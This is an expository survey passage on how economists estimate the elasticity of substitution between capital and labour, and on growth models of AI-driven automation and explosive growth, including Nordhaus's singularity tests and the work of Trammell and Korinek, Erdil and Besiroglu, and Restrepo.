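Growth theorists have often chosen the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) to suit their models, but economists can also estimate it from how firms respond when machines or workers become more expensive. In 2014 two influential accounts of labour's falling share of income relied on a σ above one, while most studies of the United States had found a lower figure. The dispute also matters for growth, because capital accumulation alone can sustain growth only if σ is above one.

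### How economists estimate the elasticity

A firm that maximises profit adds machines until the last one earns just enough to cover the cost of using it. This cost, the rental price of capital, includes interest, wear, taxes and the price of the machine. When it falls relative to the price of the firm's product, the firm uses more capital per unit of output. With a CES production function, the percentage increase is about σ times the percentage fall in the relative rental price. If that price falls by 10%, a rise of about 4% in capital per unit of output implies a σ of about 0.4, and a rise of about 12.5% implies a σ of about 1.25.

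Economists look for such responses in the history of one country, or in differences between industries, firms or countries. Chirinko and Mallick asked whether US industries in which capital became cheaper faster also increased their use of it faster, after removing whatever affected all industries in the same year.

The response takes time, since firms don't usually rebuild a factory because of one year's interest rates. Chirinko and Mallick therefore filtered the data to keep only movements with a cycle of eight years or longer, and got their estimate of about 0.4. When they included shorter movements, the estimate fell by 40% to 70%, to between 0.12 and 0.24. Studies that use unfiltered annual data can thus make capital and labour look harder to substitute than they are in the long run.

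### Why assumptions about technology matter

Technology changes along with prices, and it also affects wages. The simplest approach is to assume that technical change is neutral, meaning that it raises the productivity of capital and labour equally. It then has no effect on the ratio of wages to the rental price of capital, so economists can ignore it. But if technical change is labour-augmenting, this assumption pushes the estimated elasticity of substitution towards one.

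The CES function implies that

growth of the relative wage = [growth of capital per worker − (1 − σ) × growth of labour-augmenting technology] / σ.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, capital per worker grows by 2% a year and labour-augmenting technology grows by 1.5%. Wages then rise by 2.5% a year relative to the rental price of capital. An economist who assumes neutral technical change would divide 2 by 2.5 and conclude that σ is 0.8. If labour-augmenting technology grew by 2%, as fast as capital per worker, the estimate would be one, whatever the true value. Income shares would then be stable, as they roughly were in the United States for much of the twentieth century.

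Without that assumption, the same history, with growth of 2% in capital per worker and 2.5% in relative wages, also fits a σ of 1.25 if labour-augmenting technology grew by 4.5% a year. So national data on wages and capital cannot determine σ on their own. Economists have to add an assumption, such as that technology improved at a steady rate, or find places where prices differed but technology did not.

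### The case for a value above one

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty noted that the ratio of wealth to income in rich countries had risen since the 1970s, and that the share of income going to the owners of capital had risen too. If capital's share rises as capital becomes more plentiful, σ must be above one, unless something else is raising the share. Piketty estimated σ at between 1.3 and 1.6. He worried that further accumulation would give the owners of wealth an ever larger share of income.

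In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared countries where the price of investment goods had fallen at different rates. Labour's share tended to fall more where the price fell faster, as one would expect if firms bought so many more machines that total spending on capital rose. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated a σ of about 1.25 and attributed roughly half of the global decline in labour's share to cheaper investment goods.

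Piketty's argument holds only if σ is well above one, because he looks at income after depreciation. Suppose a machine earns 12.5% of its value a year and loses 5% to wear, leaving its owner with 7.5%. As machines become more plentiful, the 12.5% falls but the 5% does not, so the net return falls proportionally faster than the gross return. Capital's net income keeps up with output only if σ is at least 12.5/7.5, or about 1.67. Chirinko and Mallick calculate a threshold of 1.68 from 2013 figures for US corporations. Almost no direct estimates are that high.

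The rise in capital's share may also have had little to do with machines. Some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement error. If they are right, the share is weak evidence of how easily a firm can replace a worker.

Chirinko and Mallick criticise Karabarbounis and Neiman for reducing each country's history to a single trend, which discards slow movements that also contain information about the long run. Comparisons between countries have another weakness, because countries differ in their labour laws, industries and ways of recording the incomes of the self-employed, any of which could change alongside the price of machines.

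### The case for a value below one

Estimates of σ differ partly because studies use different kinds of data. *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* (Growiec and Mućk, 2015) reports that US studies that follow the economy over time or compare firms tend to find a σ of about 0.6 to 0.7, while studies that compare income shares across countries tend to find about 1.2 to 1.3.

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval compared factories in high-wage and low-wage areas of the United States. When wages rise, a factory can replace workers with capital. Factories that rely less on labour can also undercut the others and win their customers, which shifts production towards capital even if no factory changes its methods. Counting both effects, Oberfield and Raval put σ in US manufacturing at between 0.5 and 0.7.

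The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), in which Sebastian Gechert and three colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The estimates averaged 0.9 before they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour some results over others. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so a researcher who obtains one will probably suspect a mistake and try again, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets published. This raises the average, especially among imprecise studies, whose estimates vary most.

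Gechert and his colleagues also adjusted for two choices of method that raise estimates, relying on differences between countries and not using the rental price of capital. Together, the corrections lowered the average from 0.9 to 0.3, and publication bias accounted for at least half of the fall. A study would typically find 0.3 if it used the methods they consider best, so economists who prefer other methods could get a higher figure. But the corrections would have to be badly wrong for the average to be above one.

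Trammell and Korinek accept this evidence and regard Piketty's claim as contrary to the consensus. They also argue from theory that if capital and labour were already gross substitutes, growth should be accelerating and labour's share falling. Since this argument takes steady growth as given, it cannot also support a prediction of steady growth.

The argument is also weaker than it looks, because a σ slightly above one may raise growth very little. In the earlier CES economy with equal weights on capital and labour, a σ of 2 kept output per unit of capital from falling below 0.25. With Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25, the floor is only 0.03, so if 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, even an economy that saved all its output would stop growing. Other weights would give a different floor, but as long as the machines do not improve, whether σ is 0.5 or 1.25 matters much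 less for growth than for inequality.

σ can also change over time. Growiec and Mućk fitted US data since 1948 with production functions that allow this, and found that σ stayed at about 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined. In their estimates, σ is higher when capital is plentiful relative to labour, after adjusting both for technology, so a large supply of cheap machines might raise it. Whether it could rise above one depends on the equation, and one of their four versions rules this out. In that version, σ might start at 0.8 and each doubling of capital per worker might halve its distance from one, taking it to 0.9 and then 0.95 but never to one. Most of the other functions they propose allow σ to rise above one. Data from an economy where σ has always been below one are a poor guide to which equation is right.

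### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

William Nordhaus examined whether the economy shows signs of approaching the rapid acceleration that some computer scientists expect. He circulated a first draft in 2015 and a revised one in January 2017, and published the article in 2021. The revised draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), begins by noting that fast progress in computing need not speed up economic growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but people also need food, which electronic output cannot replace, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how well information can replace these other inputs.

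His model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, and the other, which he calls labour, stands for everything else. With a constant labour force,

growth of output = capital share × (improvement of capital + growth of the capital stock).

The improvement rate is constant, but the other two terms can rise. If σ is above one, capital's share rises as effective capital accumulates. Output then grows faster, and because part of output becomes new capital, the capital stock also grows faster. With a capital share of 35% and a capital stock that grows by 3% a year, a 10% improvement rate yields output growth of 4.6%. With a share of 80% and capital growth of 15%, the same improvement rate yields 20%.

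Nordhaus simulated an economy in which information capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years, which is a Type I explosion. Robin Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this economy even though the rate of innovation never changes.

This result differs from the low floor of 0.03 because machines constantly improve. Once they are more than about five times as productive as at the start, saving 30% of output is enough to replace worn-out capital and add to it indefinitely. If productivity improves by 10% a year, machines reach that level in about 17 years.

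Wages rise in the simulation, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Labour and information capital are good but imperfect substitutes, so more capital still makes each worker more productive. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year.

Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could accelerate growth by shifting spending towards products whose productivity grows quickly, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of US consumption between 1929 and 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on telecommunications, internet services and other information products rose as they became cheaper, but the six categories in this group showed no consistent pattern. Such a shift can at most raise growth to the rate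 of the fastest-growing sector, so Nordhaus looked for a singularity on the production side.

### The six tests

The 2017 draft examines six signs that an economy following his model should show.

| What Nordhaus examined | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Growth of productivity | Rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
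| Capital's share of income | Rising | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Negative: falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but still far from dominant |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss improvements in computers | Negative up to 2014 |

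The first result is less reassuring than it seems, because the elasticity of substitution between all capital and labour is an imperfect stand-in for the one the model depends on, which is between information capital and all other inputs. Nordhaus's evidence suggests that this second elasticity is above one, although it may have fallen below one for computer equipment since 2000.

The last test addresses a common objection, that statistics fail to capture what digital technology does. If official figures understate how much computers have improved, banks and shops that use computers would produce more than their measured inputs can explain, which would appear as faster productivity growth in those industries. Nordhaus found no broad increase in productivity growth among industries that use computers. The test cannot detect unmeasured improvements in products that consumers use directly, such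 as mobile phones.

For the two positive results, he calculated how long the trends would have to continue. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At its recent rate of increase, capital's actual share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital in the capital stock would take more than a century to reach 80%. Its rise came mainly from software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen.

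The published article, Nordhaus (2021), still concludes that the singularity is not near, but calls this conclusion tentative. Hanson counts six predictions in the article and reports that the data contradict four of them. This is harsher than the draft's assessment, which was three negative results and one ambiguous one.

Output growth is a better test of the model than capital's share of income. If capital initially receives 35% of income and the capital stock grows by 3% a year, the model predicts that capital's share will rise by about 0.6 percentage points a year. The US figure since 2000 is not much lower, so capital's share barely distinguishes the model's early years from what happened. But the model also predicts output growth of 4.6% a year, far more than the United States has had. This is strong evidence that the US economy is not one in which all capital improves by 10% a year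 and σ is 1.25.

It is weaker evidence against an explosion that begins in a small part of the economy. Suppose only information capital improves so fast, and it receives 5% of income. If its stock also grows by 3% a year, it adds 0.65 percentage points to growth at first, and its share of income rises by about 0.1 percentage points a year. National statistics might not reveal such a path for decades.

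The data in the 2017 draft end by 2015, well before companies began to use large language models. Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has extended Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 and found that the conclusions do not change. The update also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where an explosion could begin if machines became able to build more machines without much labour, and found little evidence of that. In September 2025 Trammell and Korinek still called the update work in progress, so other economists cannot yet check it as they can a published study. They also cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that language models had so far raised productivity only modestly.

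### How substitution could change without warning

An estimate of σ reflects the machines that firms could buy in the past, at the prices of the time, so it does not cover a machine that exists but costs too much for anyone to use. Trammell and Korinek present a model in which such a machine eventually transforms the economy, even though nothing new is invented at that point.

Suppose that production follows the Cobb-Douglas function, workers receive two-thirds of income, and capital per worker is $200,000. A worker then earns as much as $400,000 of capital. Suppose also that a robot able to do everything a worker does costs $1 million and wears out no faster than other equipment. Nobody buys the robot, because $1 million of ordinary equipment earns two and a half times a worker's wage. An economist with perfect data would therefore measure a σ of exactly one, even though the robot could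 fully replace a worker.

As capital accumulates and technology improves, wages rise relative to the return on capital. Once capital per worker passes $500,000, a worker earns as much as a million dollars of capital, and firms start to buy robots. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, the switch comes after about 46 years. If the price of robots also falls by 10% a year, it comes after about seven years. The estimate of σ would be the same in every year before the switch, so it could not be used to predict when the switch will come.

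A careful observer could still predict the switch by comparing the price of robots with wages. Real robots would probably take over some jobs before others, which would give earlier warning too. In this example, prices and capabilities are better indicators of the switch than past elasticities.

Gradual replacement of workers can also look unremarkable until the last step. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one on an aircraft doubles output per pilot. Going from one to none removes the need for pilots, and the effect of the first change doesn't help predict the effect of the second. The task models in the previous section are similar, since σ for the whole economy can stay below one until machines take over the last task.

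Automated research might give even less warning. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines began to improve machines, the change could be so rapid that little of it would appear in economic statistics beforehand. Steady growth today therefore does not rule out a sudden acceleration soon.

Sceptics can reply that a theory needs some observable evidence before people should believe it. If an approaching singularity is compatible with both steady and rising growth, growth figures cannot support the theory until the singularity has arrived. Past predictions of acceleration also have a poor record. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Ray Kurzweil's forecasts with US growth and finds that growth stayed on trend. In the years it examines, real GDP grew by more than 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from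 the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2024 that the productivity figures were a puzzle for his thesis.

Both positions can be partly right, because the same figures can be strong evidence against some theories and very weak evidence against others. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an explosion within ten years and considers ordinary statistics certain if none is coming. If a gradual explosion would have only a 20% chance of leaving the statistics looking ordinary, seeing ordinary statistics should reduce the 10% to about 2%. If a sudden explosion would have an 80% chance of doing so, the 10% should fall only to about 8%. Someone who has a sudden explosion in mind therefore loses little confidence, but still needs evidence about what the machines can do and what they cost to justify the original 10%.

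Some of this evidence would appear in research itself long before it appeared in GDP. Trammell and Korinek cite findings that capital's share in AI research and development has grown substantially and at an accelerating rate. Laboratories may just be buying more computers for their researchers to use, so a rising share does not prove that machines are replacing them. Still, a sceptic can reasonably ask for this kind of early evidence, which national accounts would largely miss.

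## 2020 to 2025: what follows if capital can replace labour in production

The evidence on substitution cannot settle whether machines will one day do everything that workers do, but economists can use growth models to work out what would follow if they did. To isolate the effect of replacing labour in production, suppose that machines take over the production of goods and services while people still do the research, so technology improves no faster than before. Trammell and Korinek analyse this case in their survey, first circulated in 2020, revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

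### A single step or a lasting acceleration

If a machine can replace a worker in every job, output becomes Y = AK + BL, where A is what one unit of capital produces by itself. Machines are part of output, so Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. As machines multiply, human work contributes a negligible share of output, and growth approaches sA − δ, the rate in the AK model. The table uses δ = 5%, the share of machines that wear out each year.

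| Machines that one machine can build in a year (A) | Growth if households save 20% | Growth if households save 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 55% |

Even perfect substitution does not guarantee fast growth, because the robots must also be cheap relative to what they produce. US capital receives about 35% of income and is worth about three years of GDP, so a dollar of capital earns about 12 cents a year. If robots earned no more than that, saving 20% of their output would replace less than half of the robots that wear out.

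Growth rises to a new constant rate if A is fixed, and follows a Type I path if A keeps rising. In an economy that saves 20% and starts with A at 1, raising A by 2% a year increases growth from 15% to 35% after 35 years and to 75% after 70. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to work on raising A. While labour is scarce, the most profitable inventions tend to be those that make workers more productive, but once machines can do all the work, improving the machines is more profitable.

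Households could in principle stop the acceleration by saving less, but better machines raise the interest rate, which rewards saving. With logarithmic utility, consumption grows at the interest rate minus the rate at which people discount the future, so an interest rate of 20% and a discount rate of 3% give consumption growth of 17%. Trammell and Korinek show that saving can fall fast enough to prevent acceleration only if people's willingness to postpone consumption shrinks towards zero as they become richer.

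### A fixed natural resource

Production also needs land, minerals and energy, and saving more does not create more land. Trammell and Korinek add a resource in fixed supply, which they call land, and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between land and all other inputs. Land then receives a constant share of income, which they set at 5%, slightly above the actual share of natural resources.

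Before automation, capital receives about 33% of income. Once machines can replace workers, it receives 95%, everything except land's share. In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, so

output growth = technology growth + capital share × output growth,

which gives

output growth = technology growth / (1 − capital share).

If technology improves by 1.33% a year, output grows by 2% a year before automation and by about 27% a year afterwards. The new rate is constant because the fixed resource prevents a Type I explosion. Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop, because more and more machines would have to share the same land.

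The economy may also take a very long time to reach the new rate. Suppose capital grows by 10% a year at first and 5% of it wears out each year. Output growth then starts at about 11% and takes about 85 years to reach 20%. By then, output would have grown by a factor of several hundred thousand, so other limits would probably matter long before growth came close to 27%.

The result also depends on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is one. If it were 0.5, output could never exceed 20 times its initial level, however many machines the economy built. Once all other inputs had grown 19-fold, output would be only ten times its initial level, and land would receive half of all income. The small share of income that resources receive today is therefore weak evidence that they will not limit a much larger economy.

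Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that a scarce complement would eventually stop growth, but they doubt this will happen soon. The resource share is not rising appreciably, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often well below one over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones. Trammell and Korinek infer from this that the share has stayed low because people kept inventing ways to use resources more productively. It would stay low in a fast-growing economy only if such inventions could keep up.

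### How rising wages lead to automation

In the earlier example of a million-dollar robot, firms began to replace workers once capital per worker passed $500,000. The same reasoning applies to a robot of any fixed price. Suppose that production is Cobb-Douglas and capital receives a share α of income. A dollar of capital then earns αY/K a year, and a worker earns (1 − α)Y/L. A robot that does one worker's job and costs c dollars is worth buying when the wage exceeds what c dollars of other equipment would earn, which happens when

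K/L > c × α/(1 − α).

With α at one third, the robot is worth buying once capital per worker exceeds half its price. If capital per worker keeps growing by 2% a year, it will eventually pass any fixed threshold, and doubling the robot's price delays the purchase by only 35 years. A robot that cost a billion dollars would be worth buying in about 390 years if capital per worker started at $200,000.

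Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can be built to do all work at some cost, growth will probably become rapid and the labour share will start to fall at some point. This also requires that wages keep rising until then and that the price of robots doesn't rise with them. If workers had to assemble the robots by hand, for example, higher wages would make the robots more expensive too.

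The switch would not necessarily lead to fast growth within a lifetime. Suppose an economy has a constant population, saves 20% of its income, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and is growing by 2% a year when firms buy the first robots. If the price of robots stays the same and general technology improves by 1.33% a year, growth is 2.9% after 50 years, 5.7% after 100 and about 14% after 150. Robots accumulate slowly because the first ones earn no more than ordinary equipment. If their price instead falls by 10% a year after the switch, growth reaches 6% after ten years and 20% after 25. Wages rise by 1.33% a year in the first case and fall by 2% a year in the second.

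### The case for growth above 30% a year

Davidson's 2021 report and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examine whether advanced AI could raise the growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Both call such growth explosive. The term refers to the speed of growth, so an economy that grew by a constant 35% a year would qualify even though its growth would not be accelerating.

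Davidson largely attributes the acceleration before 1900 to increasing returns to accumulable inputs, which then included people. Since the demographic transition, the returns to machines and technology alone have been too low for growth to accelerate. AI that could do human work would make labour accumulable again.

Critics usually object that models of explosive growth depend on special parameter values. Davidson replies that most models of constant growth do too. He thinks it about 75% likely that the last century's steady growth is explained by a growing human population, which brought a growing number of researchers. If so, growth should slow as population growth slows. He therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible, and argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase in the growth rate.

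Economists were less open to the possibility. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He points out that the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century, did not mention advanced AI and did not cover very unlikely outcomes. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

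Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways AI could lead to such growth. One is feedback through research, which can cause a Type II explosion once labour can be accumulated like capital. With a standard estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, this requires only that a 1% increase in machines and AI workers raises output by more than 0.68%.

AI workers could also multiply quickly without any technical progress. In this version of the model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and assuming that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that cost, a saving rate of about 20% would be enough for growth to reach 30%.

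The brain estimate is very uncertain, and if the true figure is ten times as high, growth in the same model is only about 6% a year. The calculation also leaves out robots. If each AI worker needed a robot costing $100,000, roughly the price of an industrial robot for spot welding, growth would be about 7%. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. Unless costs keep falling, this version, like the AK model, leads to a higher but constant growth rate.

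Finally, automation could raise the level of output so much that growth is explosive during the transition, even if it later returns to normal. The size of the increase depends on the share of tasks that machines cannot do and on the task elasticity. The table shows how many times higher output becomes if machine work in the automated tasks is practically unlimited.

| Tasks left to people | Task elasticity 0.3 | Task elasticity 0.5 | Task elasticity 0.7 |
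|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 72 | 400 | 22,000 |

A hundredfold increase takes about 17 years at 30% growth a year. If it took 50 years, growth would average less than 10% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for the task elasticity from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, 0.45 to 0.87. In the task model, these two elasticities are equal only while the set of automated tasks stays fixed. Gechert and his colleagues found an average elasticity between capital and labour of 0.3 after their corrections. If the task elasticity were also 0.3, automating 90% of tasks would raise output 27-fold instead of a hundredfold. Machine work would also have been far from unlimited in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers could then have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

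### Regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation

Erdil and Besiroglu consider several obstacles to explosive growth and judge each unlikely to prevent it by itself. Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, limit the data that companies may use, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. But the economic and military value of AI would give every country a reason to abandon such rules, and as software and hardware improve, smaller and less visible projects could train capable systems. They compare these restrictions to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

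They also cite England's attempt to keep its new industrial machinery to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines, but smugglers took both abroad. The example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from spreading. It is less relevant to rules on using AI at home, because England wanted its own factories to use the machines. Inspectors can also check whether a hospital keeps a doctor in charge, as such a rule might require, much more easily than they can find smuggled goods.

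They estimate that physical resources leave considerable room for growth. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the earth, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if resource use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow by 30% a year for about 17 years before it had increased a hundredfold. Investment might be slower to adjust. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by up to 15% in single years, so explosive growth of 30% a year would require the world economy to grow twice as fast as China's did in its best years.

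Automation might be slow, especially for physical work. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years would average only 12% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think that even a slow transition would take no more than 30 to 40 years, based on estimates of how much more computing full automation needs than the first economically important AI. They also argue that when tasks are gross complements, a steady pace of automation concentrates growth near the end, because the tasks not yet automated limit total output. This argument assumes that the last tasks can be automated.

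People might also insist on human teachers, therapists or chess players. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would realistically apply to 5% to 10% of tasks and would still allow output to rise at least a thousandfold. With values they call pessimistic (a quarter of tasks and an elasticity of one third), output would rise eightfold, which would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about eight years.

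Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and call a probability below 20% unreasonably low. They reach this judgement by weighing several uncertain objections, many of which depend on the task elasticity. If it is lower than they assume, human preferences, safety rules and unreliable AI systems all become stronger obstacles.

### Can such models describe a whole economy?

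FAI published its objections to both reports in November 2023. Besides raising the knife-edge problem of the AK model, it questioned whether increasing returns in one activity carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but people eventually have enough pizza and buy hamburgers instead, and ideas for making pizza may be of little use for making hamburgers. FAI also cited Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker worth very little.

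The knife-edge objection applies to the pure AK model but less to Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about research, because any return above 0.68 meets their condition. The Qatar example depends on what happens to other inputs. If the number of workers doubles while machines, buildings and land stay the same, each worker adds less. Trammell and Korinek liken robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. Under constant returns, immigration leaves wages unchanged once the country has built the capital to employ the newcomers. The objection based on Qatar is therefore strongest where some input cannot grow with the workforce, as in the model with a fixed natural resource.

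FAI's more unusual argument is that even if AI workers can produce without limit, the buyers are still people, who have only 24 hours a day to enjoy the products. FAI expects that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, profits would collapse, as they do when a developer builds cities that nobody lives in.

In these growth models, consumption can rise while capital accumulates. In an AK economy that saves 20% of its output, people consume the other 80%, and consumption grows as fast as the capital stock. The models do assume that people always want more. If people became satisfied, they would have less reason to invest. In reply to a similar objection, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if consumers' preferences held down measured output.

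FAI predicts a dramatic but temporary speed-up as AI spreads through the economy, followed by steady growth. It argues that growth probably could not stay at 30% a year. It also disputes the comparison with China, because China was catching up from a low level of income. It argues that present institutions in countries that are already rich could not cope with such rapid change.

### Machines that only build machines

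The basic model treats machines and consumer goods as the same product. In a 2022 article that Trammell and Korinek discuss, Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray emphasise that capital can drive fast growth once machines can reproduce themselves, even if making consumer goods still requires people.

Suppose automated factories increase the capital stock by 15% a year. If consumer goods are produced according to a Cobb-Douglas function in which capital has a share of one third, consumption grows by 5% a year, and workers continue to receive two-thirds of spending on consumer goods. If the machines also keep getting better at building machines, consumption growth accelerates without a decline in labour's share of that spending.

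This outcome depends on an elasticity of exactly one in the consumer sector. If it were 0.5, machines could multiply without limit while consumption approached a ceiling, as output did in the earlier CES example, unless technology made workers more productive. If it were above one, labour's share would fall. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat fast growth with a stable labour share as possible but unlikely. The example still shows that robot factories could make the number of machines grow explosively long before households could buy much more of what they want.

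### When automation outruns capital

The task models of the previous decade usually assumed that there were enough machines to do every task that could be automated. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens when the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than firms can build the machines. Korinek and Suh use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can.

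The next table uses the earlier economy with a task elasticity of 0.5, now with one unit of labour and a fixed stock of four units of capital.

| Tasks that machines can do | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Wage | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Return on a unit of capital | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour share | 98% | 90% | 64% | 20% | 20% |

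Wages rise at first, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks and the output of those tasks is scarce, but then fall sharply. When machines can do 80% of the tasks, every task receives five units of work, whether from people or machines, so human work is no longer scarcer than machine work. If machines become able to do more tasks, there are too few machines to take over the new tasks completely, so some people continue to do work that machines could do, and their work is worth exactly as much as a machine's.

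Capital and labour are now perfect substitutes at the margin, although people still do some tasks that machines cannot. Each additional machine adds one unit of output, as in an AK economy, so those tasks do not limit growth for the time being.

This phase ends if automation stops. Suppose it stops at 90% of tasks, the economy saves 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. After about four and a half years, capital passes nine units and labour becomes scarce again. The wage then eventually rises from 1 to about 64, but output levels off at about 80. Human tasks will limit growth unless their share of all tasks shrinks at least as fast as capital per worker grows.

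Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them. Output and wages grow for ever at roughly the pace of the past century.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation.
- In the aggressive scenario, this takes only five years. Growth in the two AGI scenarios is around ten times as fast as under business as usual, especially in this one.
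- In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse and then recover once capital has caught up.

The scenarios differ mainly in how complex human tasks are. Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do it. Some work may always be left for people if complexity has no upper limit, but steadily improving machines will reach any limit in a finite time. The brain's limited computing capacity suggests that a limit exists, though society might still reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges or priests.

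The predictions about wages are less certain than those about output. Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of such a model can fit today's data equally well but imply different wages after full automation. Economists cannot infer from past wages how much a worker will produce compared with a machine that does not yet exist.

### Does the work left to people hold back growth?

In Baumol's argument, growth slows if people keep doing some essential work themselves. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks which kinds of work could have this effect in the long run. He assumes that AI can do any task with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

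He calls work a bottleneck when output can grow indefinitely only if the amount or value of that work does too. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are possible examples. He calls work supplementary when output can keep growing while the amount and value of that work remain limited, as may be true of arts and crafts or hospitality.

Restrepo's main result is that firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If only people did such work, its value would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute that could do it, and firms would switch. The logic resembles that of Trammell and Korinek's expensive robot. Firms may leave some supplementary work to people, but only because it never becomes valuable enough to automate. In Hanson's economy with permanently human jobs, by contrast, the value of those jobs kept rising, so firms would eventually automate them if compute could do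 them at any finite cost.

From then on, output is the sum of what compute produces and what people add. If a nurse's hour takes 100 units of compute to replace and each unit could otherwise produce 50 cents of output, the nurse earns at most $50 an hour. Her wage cannot exceed that limit as the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output eventually grows as fast as compute. According to figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If computing capacity kept growing at that pace, output growth would approach 29% a year and stay there.

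Some work may be impossible to replace with any amount of compute. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, for instance in an AI therapist that is always available and knows the patient perfectly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that this works for professional sport, where the human struggle is much of what people pay to see. They add that this may not matter for growth, because output can still grow without limit if people are willing to substitute other products for sport.

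Their more serious objections concern the other assumptions. Assuming constant returns to labour and compute alone ignores scarce materials, which could limit growth even if machines did all the work. As people become richer, they also spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care and education, so work that is supplementary today could become more important.

Compute may not keep growing so fast either. Thompson and colleagues report that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that using people would remain cheaper than automation for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

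Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model cannot show whether growth would accelerate. If firms spend a constant fraction of output on compute and the price of compute stays the same, growth settles at a constant rate, as it does with robots. If the price keeps falling at a steady rate, growth follows a Type I path until materials, energy or some other scarce input limits it.

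## 2017 to 2026: what follows if capital can replace labour in research

Machines that replace workers in production raise output but do not by themselves make technology improve faster. If machines did research, higher output could feed back into better technology, and growth could accelerate even if people still made all the goods. Whether growth would accelerate depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

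### From some research tasks to all of them

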